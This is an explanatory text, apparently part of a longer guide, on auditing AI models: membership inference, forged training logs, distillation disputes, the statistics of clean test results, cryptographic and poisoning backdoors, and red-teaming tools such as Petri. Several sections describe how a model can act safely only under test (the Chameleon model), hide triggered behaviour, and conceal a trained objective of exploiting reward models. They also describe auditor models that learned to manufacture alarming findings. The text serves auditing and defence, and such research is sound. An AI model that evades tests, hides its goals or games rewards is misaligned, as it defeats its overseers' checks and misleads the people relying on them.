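A client can plant examples only before training. Afterwards, an auditor can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular example. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, define the task as a game. The model's owner tosses a coin to choose between showing the auditor a training example and a fresh one from the same source, and the auditor has to say which it is. Guessing succeeds half the time, so a useful method has to do better.

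Training on a text usually makes a model assign it a higher probability, which is the main clue that the text was used. But a standard letter about a missed payment is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the original method addressed this with "shadow models". The auditor trains imitations of the suspect model, some with the disputed example and some without, and checks which group the suspect model's outputs resemble more. This takes a lot of compute for a large model. To test whether a text was used in fine-tuning, the auditor can use less compute by measuring how much more probable the text became between the base model and the fine-tuned one. This also accounts for the possibility that the base model had already seen the text in pre-training.

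Membership inference works less well on large language models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, these models train on more data with fewer passes, so they overfit less to any single example. The memory-order test in the previous section detects similarly faint traces. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, perhaps with several passes, should leave clearer traces than pre-training. Even so, an auditor should not base a finding on a single letter.

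Dataset inference avoids relying on single examples by combining the faint signals from many. Suppose the insurer has 20,000 exchanges, gives a random 10,000 to the developer and keeps the rest secret. The auditor pairs each exchange from the agreed data with one of the secret ones and checks which the model finds more probable. If the developer used neither group, the exchange from the agreed data should win about half the time. Suppose training on it raises that to 53 percent:

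- One pair is almost worthless as evidence.
- With 1,000 pairs, the expected result is 530 wins, which has a p-value of about 0.03.
- With 10,000 pairs, it is 5,300 wins, and the p-value is about one in a billion.

If the developer trained on only 30 percent of the data, the expected number of wins among 10,000 pairs falls to 5,090, which would give a p-value of about 0.04. The auditor might still detect that the developer used some of the data. But a small excess of wins could also mean that the developer used all of it and each exchange affected the model only slightly, so the test can't measure how much of the data the developer used.

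The split must be random so that other differences between the groups aren't mistaken for evidence of training. If the agreed exchanges were from 2024 and the secret ones from 2026, the model might find one group more probable because products or wording had changed. Such a difference is called a confounder, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for membership inference that controls for confounders. An auditor who arrives after training may have no comparable group of unused texts. Repetitive data can also make training harder to detect. If the secret exchanges are nearly identical to the agreed ones, training on one group makes both more probable, and the difference between them shrinks.

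### How a developer can forge a denial

Even a correct finding that a model was trained on a particular example may not settle a dispute. Kong and colleagues show that the developer can still produce a plausible record of having trained the model without it.

Each training step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples. A developer can keep a log of the batches and the resulting weights so that someone else can repeat the steps. To remove a disputed example from the log, the developer draws many alternative batches that don't contain it, then replaces the original batch with the one that produces the most similar adjustment. Anyone who repeats the step will get almost the same weights as the log shows. Even reruns of an accurate log rarely match it exactly, so a checker has to tolerate small differences, and the forgery stays within that tolerance.

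Kong and colleagues produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8 percent of the training examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They conclude that someone who relies on membership inference can't "go to court" with the result. More than one set of data fits the same model, as with the straight line in the first section.

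This objection is serious for claims about one ordinary example, such as a routine letter that resembles thousands of others, but it matters less for claims about the insurer's whole dataset. Kong and colleagues removed one example at a time and replaced it with others from the same dataset. A developer denying that it used any of the 10,000 exchanges would have to find substitutes elsewhere that had the same effect on the weights. The experiments also used image classifiers, which are far smaller than language models.

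The method fails for outliers, which are examples unlike anything else in the data. Planted examples are outliers by design, because ordinary insurance letters would not teach a model to say "copper weather keeps its own receipts". Planted examples should therefore be much harder to explain away than ordinary letters, although Kong and colleagues did not test them.

### Evidence that one developer trained on another's model

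Outputs also featured in a 2026 dispute about distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. That July, the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3. Shortly afterwards, GenK's *Kimi K3 của Trung Quốc bất ngờ tự nhận là Claude* (2026) reported that K3 had identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, and that this had led to suspicions of distillation.

The name a model gives itself is weak evidence of how it was trained. A system prompt can change the name. A model could also learn to call itself Claude from the many transcripts on the web in which a chatbot does so, even if its developer never sent Claude a question.

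Within days, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models. AI experts objected that the accusation lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee noted sarcastically that K3 had come out only 15 days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, one of the models Moonshot had allegedly copied. The timing is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't address whether Moonshot distilled earlier versions of Claude.

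Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies in February, with much more specific evidence, none of which came from testing the companies' models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

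Account records can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not that it trained a particular model on them. Anthropic's evidence of training is strongest for MiniMax, the third company it accused. Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model that Anthropic believes it was training, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Training is the obvious explanation, but it remains an inference. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its logs.

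The accusations continued in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included further distillation cases, and CyberScoop reported that these involved seven Chinese labs. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law.

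A chatbot might also call itself Claude because its operator forwarded the question to Claude. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded customers' requests this way. If so, some customers who asked a Moonshot chatbot its name may have received Claude's answer. An auditor would have to rule that out before treating the answer as evidence of how Moonshot trained its model.

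## Working out how much a clean test result proves

The tests described so far look for signs that a developer did something, such as starting from a particular base model or training on the agreed data. The claim that the developer used nothing else is harder to support. An auditor can at most get a clean result, meaning that a round of tests turned up no sign of anything else. How much that result proves depends on how often those tests would detect something else if the developer had used it, which can range from nearly always to never.

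### The upper limit after zero failures

Suppose the auditor sends the insurer's chatbot 30 randomly chosen customer questions and finds nothing wrong with the answers. Let *p* be the share of all customer questions that would get a bad answer. One random question gets a good answer with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent questions all get good answers with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can work out how high *p* would have to be for this to happen only 5 percent of the time:

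(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 questions, *p* is 9.5 percent. The true rate may well be zero, but if it were above 9.5 percent, 30 questions would have produced at least one bad answer more than 95 percent of the time. For larger numbers of tests, *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to 0.1 percent. At that rate, a chatbot used ten million times a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the same relationship in reverse. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that affects a share *ε* of the test questions, an auditor needs about 3/*ε* tests, or about three million for a failure that affects one question in a million.

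Published evaluations often report zero failures without giving an upper limit on the failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". One evaluation they cite found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which gives an upper limit of about 0.11 percent. They also fine-tuned a small model to write code that compares passwords safely. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures from either the original model or the fine-tuned one, so the results couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

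The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor or the grading program misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which may not hold when a prompt is repeated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers for each combination of prompt and model. All three answers were safe in 81.7 percent of combinations, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. Three safe answers to one prompt show only that its failure rate is probably below 63 percent. If the failures come from a few prompts that fail almost every time, asking 1,000 prompts three times each counts as about 1,000 tests, not 3,000, so the upper limit is 0.3 percent.

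### Tests that differ from real use

The upper limit applies to real use only if the auditor samples test questions from the same mix that users ask. Suppose the chatbot gives bad advice whenever it is asked about floods, and the auditor samples questions from a dry summer, when one in 10,000 mentions them. A sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of including no flood questions. If one question in 20 is about floods that winter, the failure rate is 5 percent, fifty times the auditor's upper limit.

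A better formula cannot fix this. Srivastava proves a lower bound on the error of any method that estimates the risk from such tests. With the numbers above, any such method's average error in the worst case is at least 0.9 percentage points, because a safe model and an unsafe one usually give the auditor identical answers. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers helps only if those answers help predict which inputs cause failures. If those inputs are scattered at random and the other answers reveal nothing about them, *m* questions have at most an *m* × *ε* chance of hitting one, however the auditor chooses the questions.

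A planted trigger can be far rarer than a question about floods. Suppose somebody trained the model to misbehave only when a message contains a particular sequence of ten tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 10^45 such sequences (32,000^10). An auditor who tried a billion every second would need more than 10^28 years to try them all.

The 0.1 percent limit from 3,000 clean tests is still correct for the failure rate in ordinary use, because ordinary customers will almost never type the trigger. But anyone who knows the trigger can produce the behaviour whenever they like, and the rate in ordinary use doesn't measure that risk.

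### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When failures are rare but have no secret trigger, an auditor can sometimes estimate their frequency without seeing any. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure:

1. For each prompt, estimate the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The auditor can sample many answers, or use token probabilities to calculate how likely one specific bad answer is.
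2. Take the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such high-scoring prompts are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

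The line is simple to interpret if each probability is written as a power of ten. Suppose the elicitation probability is about 10^-6 for the worst prompt in 100 and about 10^-4 for the worst in 1,000. With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. An auditor who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failure.

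Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72 percent over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 prompts. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

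They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average.

The experiments covered real use at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. If an auditor ran 3,000 tests on a chatbot that gets ten million questions a day, the chatbot's use would exceed that range on the first day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but they did not test this. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so their results don't cover attackers who adapt or customers who start asking about something new.

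Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the forecast can fail. It works only if the highest scores continue along the line and the test set includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability, on any one prompt, that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

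A trigger violates the second requirement completely. If the model behaves normally without the ten tokens, its scores on customer questions give no information about how it behaves when the tokens are present, and the line would look the same for an honestly trained model.

Other methods make rare failures common enough to count, then adjust the estimate to recover the original rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from an unsafe version of a model and weight each one by how likely the real model is to produce it. They can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and exaggerate the difference in whichever direction makes the failure frequent. With about 1,000 graded answers, they estimated rates down to about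 one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

The second method needs two checkpoints and the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which a customer testing a chatbot won't normally have. An auditor also has to name the failure before estimating its frequency, and the estimate applies only to the prompts used. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume excessive resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts.

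### How far a clean result should change a belief

The auditor can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the developer broke the agreement. This requires a prior probability, which is how likely a departure seemed before the tests, and the share of departures that the tests would catch. An upper limit on the failure rate is a different quantity from this probability.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 developers, or 5 percent, have departed from their agreements, and that the test never flags an honest developer. If the test detects 35.5 percent of departures, it flags about 18 of the 50. The other 32 pass along with the 950 honest developers, so a developer that passes still has a 3.3 percent chance of having departed. If the test detects 58 percent, 21 of the 971 developers that pass have departed, or 2.2 percent. Both detection rates come from experiments that the next section describes.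 A test that detects no departures leaves the probability at 5 percent, however many questions it contains.

In general, if the prior probability of a departure is *π* and the test catches a share *d* of departures, the probability after a clean result is *π*(1 − *d*) / (*π*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *π*). To lower the probability from 5 percent to 1 percent, the test would have to catch about 81 percent of departures. The prior matters just as much. If the auditor had good reason to put it at 30 percent, a clean result from the test that catches 58 percent of departures would lower it to 15 percent.

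A positive result changes the probability much more, raising it from 5 percent to 100 percent, because this imaginary test never gives false alarms. Real tests do give false alarms, so a detection usually proves less.

How much repeating the test helps depends on why it misses some departures. An auditor who multiplies the miss rates together is assuming that every miss is due to chance. Suppose a clean result from the test that catches 58 percent of departures has reduced the probability of a departure to 2.2 percent. If the test misses the other 42 percent only by chance, a second clean result reduces the probability to 0.9 percent. If the method can't find those departures at all, the probability stays at 2.2 percent however many times the test is repeated.

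Combining Bayes' rule with the earlier formula shows how much the same 3,000 clean tests are worth against different departures, again starting from 5 percent:

| Share of test questions that expose the departure | Chance that 3,000 tests all miss it | Probability of this departure after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 3.8% |
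| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 4.99% |
| 1 in 10^45 (a random ten-token trigger) | Practically 100% | 5% |

An auditor who reports "3,000 tests, no failures" has therefore not said how likely a departure is, because that depends on which row applies, and the auditor can't tell from the test results which one does.

### Models that a set of tests can't tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the case in which tests catch nothing into a theorem. Its subject is whether tests can verify a model's alignment, meaning whether the model follows the intended goals in every situation. The argument applies equally to an auditor trying to rule out undisclosed training. It uses four definitions:

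- An *evaluation regime* is a testing procedure together with the finite set of conversations it can produce.
- A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how the model would behave in every possible conversation, including those outside the tests.
- A model is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on some signal that is statistically related to whether a test is taking place. The signal could be a phrase in the system prompt or the style of the questions. The model doesn't need to understand what the signal means.
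- A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis would produce exactly the same probabilities of test results.

The theorem has three assumptions. The auditor observes only a finite set of conversations. The model is complex enough to make its behaviour depend on the signal. And there are at least two hypotheses that agree in every conversation the tests can produce but differ in some other conversation. The proof then takes a few steps:

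1. Take two such hypotheses. One might be a chatbot that always behaves well, and the other a chatbot that behaves well only when the signs of a test are present.
2. The probability of a test transcript depends on how the auditor chooses each message and how the model chooses each reply, averaged over the signals that may be present during testing.
3. The auditor uses the same procedure in both cases, and the two hypotheses give the same probabilities for every reply, so every transcript is equally likely under both.
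4. The auditor calculates all scores and pass rates from the transcripts, so these have the same probabilities too.
5. Any rule for accepting or rejecting models therefore accepts both equally often.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its third assumption, because tests can't separate two models that behave identically in every possible test. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents it as conditional rather than universal. It still corrects the common mistake of expecting more tests of the same kind to settle the question eventually. Its practical importance depends on whether people can build such pairs of models.

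Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the problem with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe route in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent.

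The second illustration is a real language model, which Santos-Grueiro calls Chameleon. It is the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples, each with one of two system prompts. The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" when the system prompt told the model it was being evaluated, and a label meaning "comply" when it described normal deployment. On new user prompts, the model gave the right label every time.

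The switch worked only with the exact system prompts used in training. Santos-Grueiro reworded them without changing their meaning and ran 2,880 more tests. The model gave the intended label in 15.9 percent of them, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither label. Among the 1,440 reworded deployment prompts, only one produced "comply".

An auditor who reworded the evaluation prompt would have noticed that the model's behaviour depended on the exact wording, which is a reason to investigate. But rewording the deployment prompt would almost never have revealed the hidden behaviour itself.

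Chameleon shows that someone can build a model with this kind of switch using only a single graphics processor. It doesn't show that models develop such switches without anyone intending it, and the outputs were labels rather than harmful behaviour. A later section covers the evidence that real models recognise tests.

The paper also suggests a remedy, which is to give the model less information about whether it is being tested. The less it has, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If *I* is the amount of that information, measured in natural-logarithm units, the probability of any given kind of response can differ by at most √(2*I*). With *I* at 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, and with no information it is zero. Auditors can therefore benefit from making their tests look like ordinary traffic, but this limits only the average difference. A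 ten-token trigger that somebody uses once in ten million conversations barely affects the average.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Cryptography can be used to build two models that no practical set of queries can tell apart. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as a few odd cents in the amount requested.

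The backdoor uses a digital signature, which is a method of proving who wrote a message. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen many signatures on other messages.

The company builds a signature checker into the program. It treats most of the application as the message and the last few digits of its numbers as a possible signature. In an ordinary application, those digits are not a valid signature, so the original program makes the decision. If someone with the secret key has chosen the digits to sign the application, the checker overrides the original program and approves the loan.

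The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and altered programs disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do this, however it chooses its queries, if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

The result is narrower than the word "undetectable" suggests. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not to chatbots. The company also has to construct part of the network deliberately, which takes more than adding examples to the training data. The guarantee covers only black-box testing. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature checker from an auditor who can inspect the network, although they think this might be possible in some cases.

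They do prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, which is that an auditor can't efficiently detect the backdoor even with all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the initial weights. In the insurance example, the developer could keep its promises about data and training steps and still plant a backdoor, unless the agreement also covers where the random numbers come from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended undetectable backdoors to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extended them, in more general deep networks, to backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has.

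A client may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the results, which would scramble a signature hidden in the input's last few digits. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes the backdoor relies on, and a company that knows about the defence can design around it. Further training is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some kinds of task a client can reduce or remove a backdoor's effect using queries alone.

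Another option is to check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has the whole model and must decide whether a given input is a trigger. The defender can succeed if the model is simple enough and the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who chooses the trigger can defeat the defence, and a developer planting a backdoor could normally choose it.

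### What tests still catch

For many departures, these results rule out only certainty, which no audit provides anyway. A clean result from tests that would expose a departure 95 percent of the time is still strong evidence against it. But when the honest model and the altered one give the same answers to every test, a clean result is no evidence either way, and any confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the developer's motives or records.

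Careless and accidental departures are usually easier to catch. A developer that loaded the wrong file, or missed harmful examples in its data, had no reason to hide the effects behind a trigger. If the mistake spoils one answer in 100, about 300 representative tests have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Replacing the model with a cheaper one also affects many answers, so the identity tests can often detect it.

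A developer that wants to hide a departure with little effort might try to do it entirely through the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this can't produce the kind of protection that digital signatures provide. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, the same training procedure can teach a defender's model to recognise it with no more examples than the attacker used.

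Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender improved together as the number of examples increased. Neither did better than chance when the secret was a cryptographically hard rule.

This helps an investigator who has the weights and already has some inputs that trigger the backdoor, perhaps after an incident, but not an auditor who still has to find the first one. A fixed phrase of ten random tokens is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess, so a developer doesn't need cryptography to get past black-box tests.

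Suppose the auditor's 5 percent suspicion consists of a 4 percent chance of a careless departure and a 1 percent chance of one hidden behind a trigger. Among 1,000 developers, 40 would be careless and 10 would have triggers. Tests that catch 95 percent of the careless departures and none of the hidden ones leave 12 departures among 962 clean results, or 1.2 percent. Ten of those 12 involve triggers. More tests of the same kind could find the remaining two careless developers, but they could not bring the probability of a departure below about 1 percent.

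## Searching for undisclosed behaviour by red-teaming

Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives bad advice only to customers who mention a lawyer, which happens in one question in 10,000. An auditor who samples 3,000 ordinary questions will probably see nothing wrong, but one who thinks to mention a lawyer will find the fault in minutes. Red-teaming is behavioural evaluation in which testers try to provoke bad or concealed behaviour. The upper limits on failure rates from the previous section don't apply to it, because the questions aren't a random sample of real ones. But red-teaming is more likely to find a fault if the auditor's questions come close to what triggers it.

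### How an audit proceeds

An auditor begins by guessing what somebody might have trained into the model. Some guesses come from the agreement, since anything it forbids is worth testing, and others come from asking who would profit. The insurer's chatbot might talk customers out of valid claims, or send them all to one repair firm. The guesses matter because audits are limited by the scenarios the auditor can anticipate, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

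The auditor then tests each guess in many settings and under many identities. They might ask the same question about a burst pipe while posing as a pensioner, a landlord, a journalist or an employee of the insurer, either in the first message or after twenty friendly ones.

When an auditor finds an odd answer, matched cases help show what triggered it. Suppose the chatbot seems to discourage older customers from claiming. The auditor writes two messages that are identical except that one customer is 35 and the other is 75, and sends each message 200 times. The chatbot discourages the younger customer 18 times and the older one 40 times. If age made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. The auditor should still try other wordings, because the effect may be specific to this message.

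Anthropic has automated this step in a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour in the wild and then edits the prompts to find out what explains it. It collects 30 answers to each edited prompt, which is enough to reveal a large effect but usually too few to detect a gap as small as the one in the insurance example.

A person or a second model also has to judge which answers count as discouragement, using written criteria and preferably without knowing which customer each answer went to. Testing many guesses produces false alarms, so the final count should use only new conversations.

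The last step is to repeat the test on the named base model with the same system prompt. If that model discourages the older customer just as often, the fine-tuning did not introduce the habit. If it treats both customers alike, the habit probably came from something the developer did later. An auditor without the base model can compare the chatbot with other companies' models, as *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does, but the result may depend on which models are chosen. That method, too, is meant to confirm a suspicion about a particular subject, not to discover new ones.

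### Sampling outside the assistant role

A chatbot normally writes in the role of an assistant, and developers who train it not to disclose something usually do so in that role. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, found that a model may reveal more when it writes in a different role. An auditor has several ways to arrange this:

- **Prefilling.** The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.
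- **User sampling.** The model writes the customer's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Text completion.** The auditor drops the conversation format and supplies raw text to continue, such as "An internal review of the claims chatbot found that it".
- **Narration.** The model continues a third-person account of what "the assistant" is doing and why.

A language model will readily complete a sentence about an internal review with an invented scandal, so the auditor has to treat the completion as a lead and check it with matched cases.

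These methods also need more control than a customer has. User sampling and text completion require access to the raw text the model receives, which a chat window doesn't give. Many leading models no longer accept prefilling either, so Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* turns it off by default.

### What Petri does

Petri is an open-source program that automates much of a behavioural audit. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company launched it in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that other companies would regard the results as neutral.

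The current version, Petri 3, uses three models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains how an audit runs:

1. A person supplies a seed, which is a short description of a scenario. One built-in seed tells the auditor model to play somebody at the start of a manic episode and to see whether the target goes along with their destructive plans.
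2. The auditor model writes a system prompt for the target, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends the first message. In this example, the user wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night.
3. The target replies. If it tries to use a tool, the auditor model makes up the result, and no real code runs.
4. The auditor model continues the conversation or returns to an earlier point and tries another approach. It remembers the abandoned branch, but the target does not.
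5. The judge reads the transcript, gives it a score from 1 to 10 on each of a set of dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and cites the messages behind each score.

Meridian Labs supplies more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and conversations can last up to 30 turns by default. Some dimensions measure the quality of the audit itself, such as whether the scenario was plausible, and a user should read those scores first.

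Returning to an earlier point in the conversation lets an auditor model compare matched cases quickly, but it makes rare behaviour look common. If a bad answer has a 5 percent chance of appearing on any one branch, an auditor that tries ten branches will find it at least once about 40 percent of the time. The share of alarming transcripts is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see the behaviour. To estimate that frequency, a user can run Bloom, a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes another add-on, which tests the model inside real coding software with the system prompt and tools it would have in use.

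The built-in seeds cover general concerns, so someone auditing the insurer's chatbot would have to write seeds about claims and customers. Petri automates the conversations, but the auditor still has to suspect something, or at least choose an area to investigate.

Automated auditors can also report problems that don't exist. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded an auditor model according to how concerning its findings looked. It learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the target for a confession. They had better results when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the training targets had no problems. The resulting auditor ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and treating the target's answers as data, and its score for avoiding false positives stayed above 99 percent.

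### The auditing game with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team hides a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one at Anthropic with four teams of investigators, who did not know what the flaw was or how the model had acquired it.

The flaw concerned reward models, which are models that imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The hidden objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly, even where it had learned that the rating was wrong. The researchers trained this into Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in stages:

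1. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They then trained the model on fictional articles, academic papers and webinar transcripts describing these mistakes. This gave the model the information but did not make it act on it.
2. They used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the 52 mistakes.
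3. Alongside this, they trained it never to admit the reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models punish such admissions.

The finished model also exploited the five mistakes left out of the second stage, and new ones that the researchers described to it during testing. The model had learned that reward models give high scores to all 52 behaviours, which otherwise had nothing in common. Marks and colleagues therefore concluded that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

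The investigators began with an open-ended search. The organisers then told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors.

Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. In reading notes on the paper, chrisg777 writes that only two of the three could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept.

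The three teams with weights and data won. All of them found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors. After that, they could read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. They used several methods to get that far:

- They chatted with the model and catalogued its many quirks, such as adding chocolate to sushi.
- They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
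- They prefilled an answer with the start of a supposed private note about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by naming reward models.
- They used sparse autoencoders. In the fastest team, a single researcher needed only 90 minutes. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features it activated and found one that responded to text about reward-model errors.

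The fastest win may not have required the sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data by meaning and found the documents just as well.

The fourth team failed to work out the cause of the model's odd behaviour from its answers, even though the organisers had described at least one example. This result fits the argument that behaviour underdetermines training, but one team's failure is weak evidence, and this team lacked both weights and data. The winning teams also had an advantage because a small part of their data contained the complete answer. Marks and colleagues warn that real training data may contain nothing like that, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

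Later work suggests that concealment can be even harder to overcome. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They report that in the original experiment, user sampling revealed information about the reward models' errors in 1.2 percent of samples, and narration did so in 11.4 percent. At those rates, an auditor who took a hundred samples would probably see a clue. In the replication, both methods worked until the researchers trained the model against disclosure, after which they almost never worked. That training covered only the assistant role, but it also reduced disclosure in the other roles.

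AI agents have also played the original game. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, training data and interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. The rate rose to 42 percent when another program ran many such agents in parallel and combined their findings. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, exposed seven of ten implanted behaviours in other models, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to recognise the behaviours.

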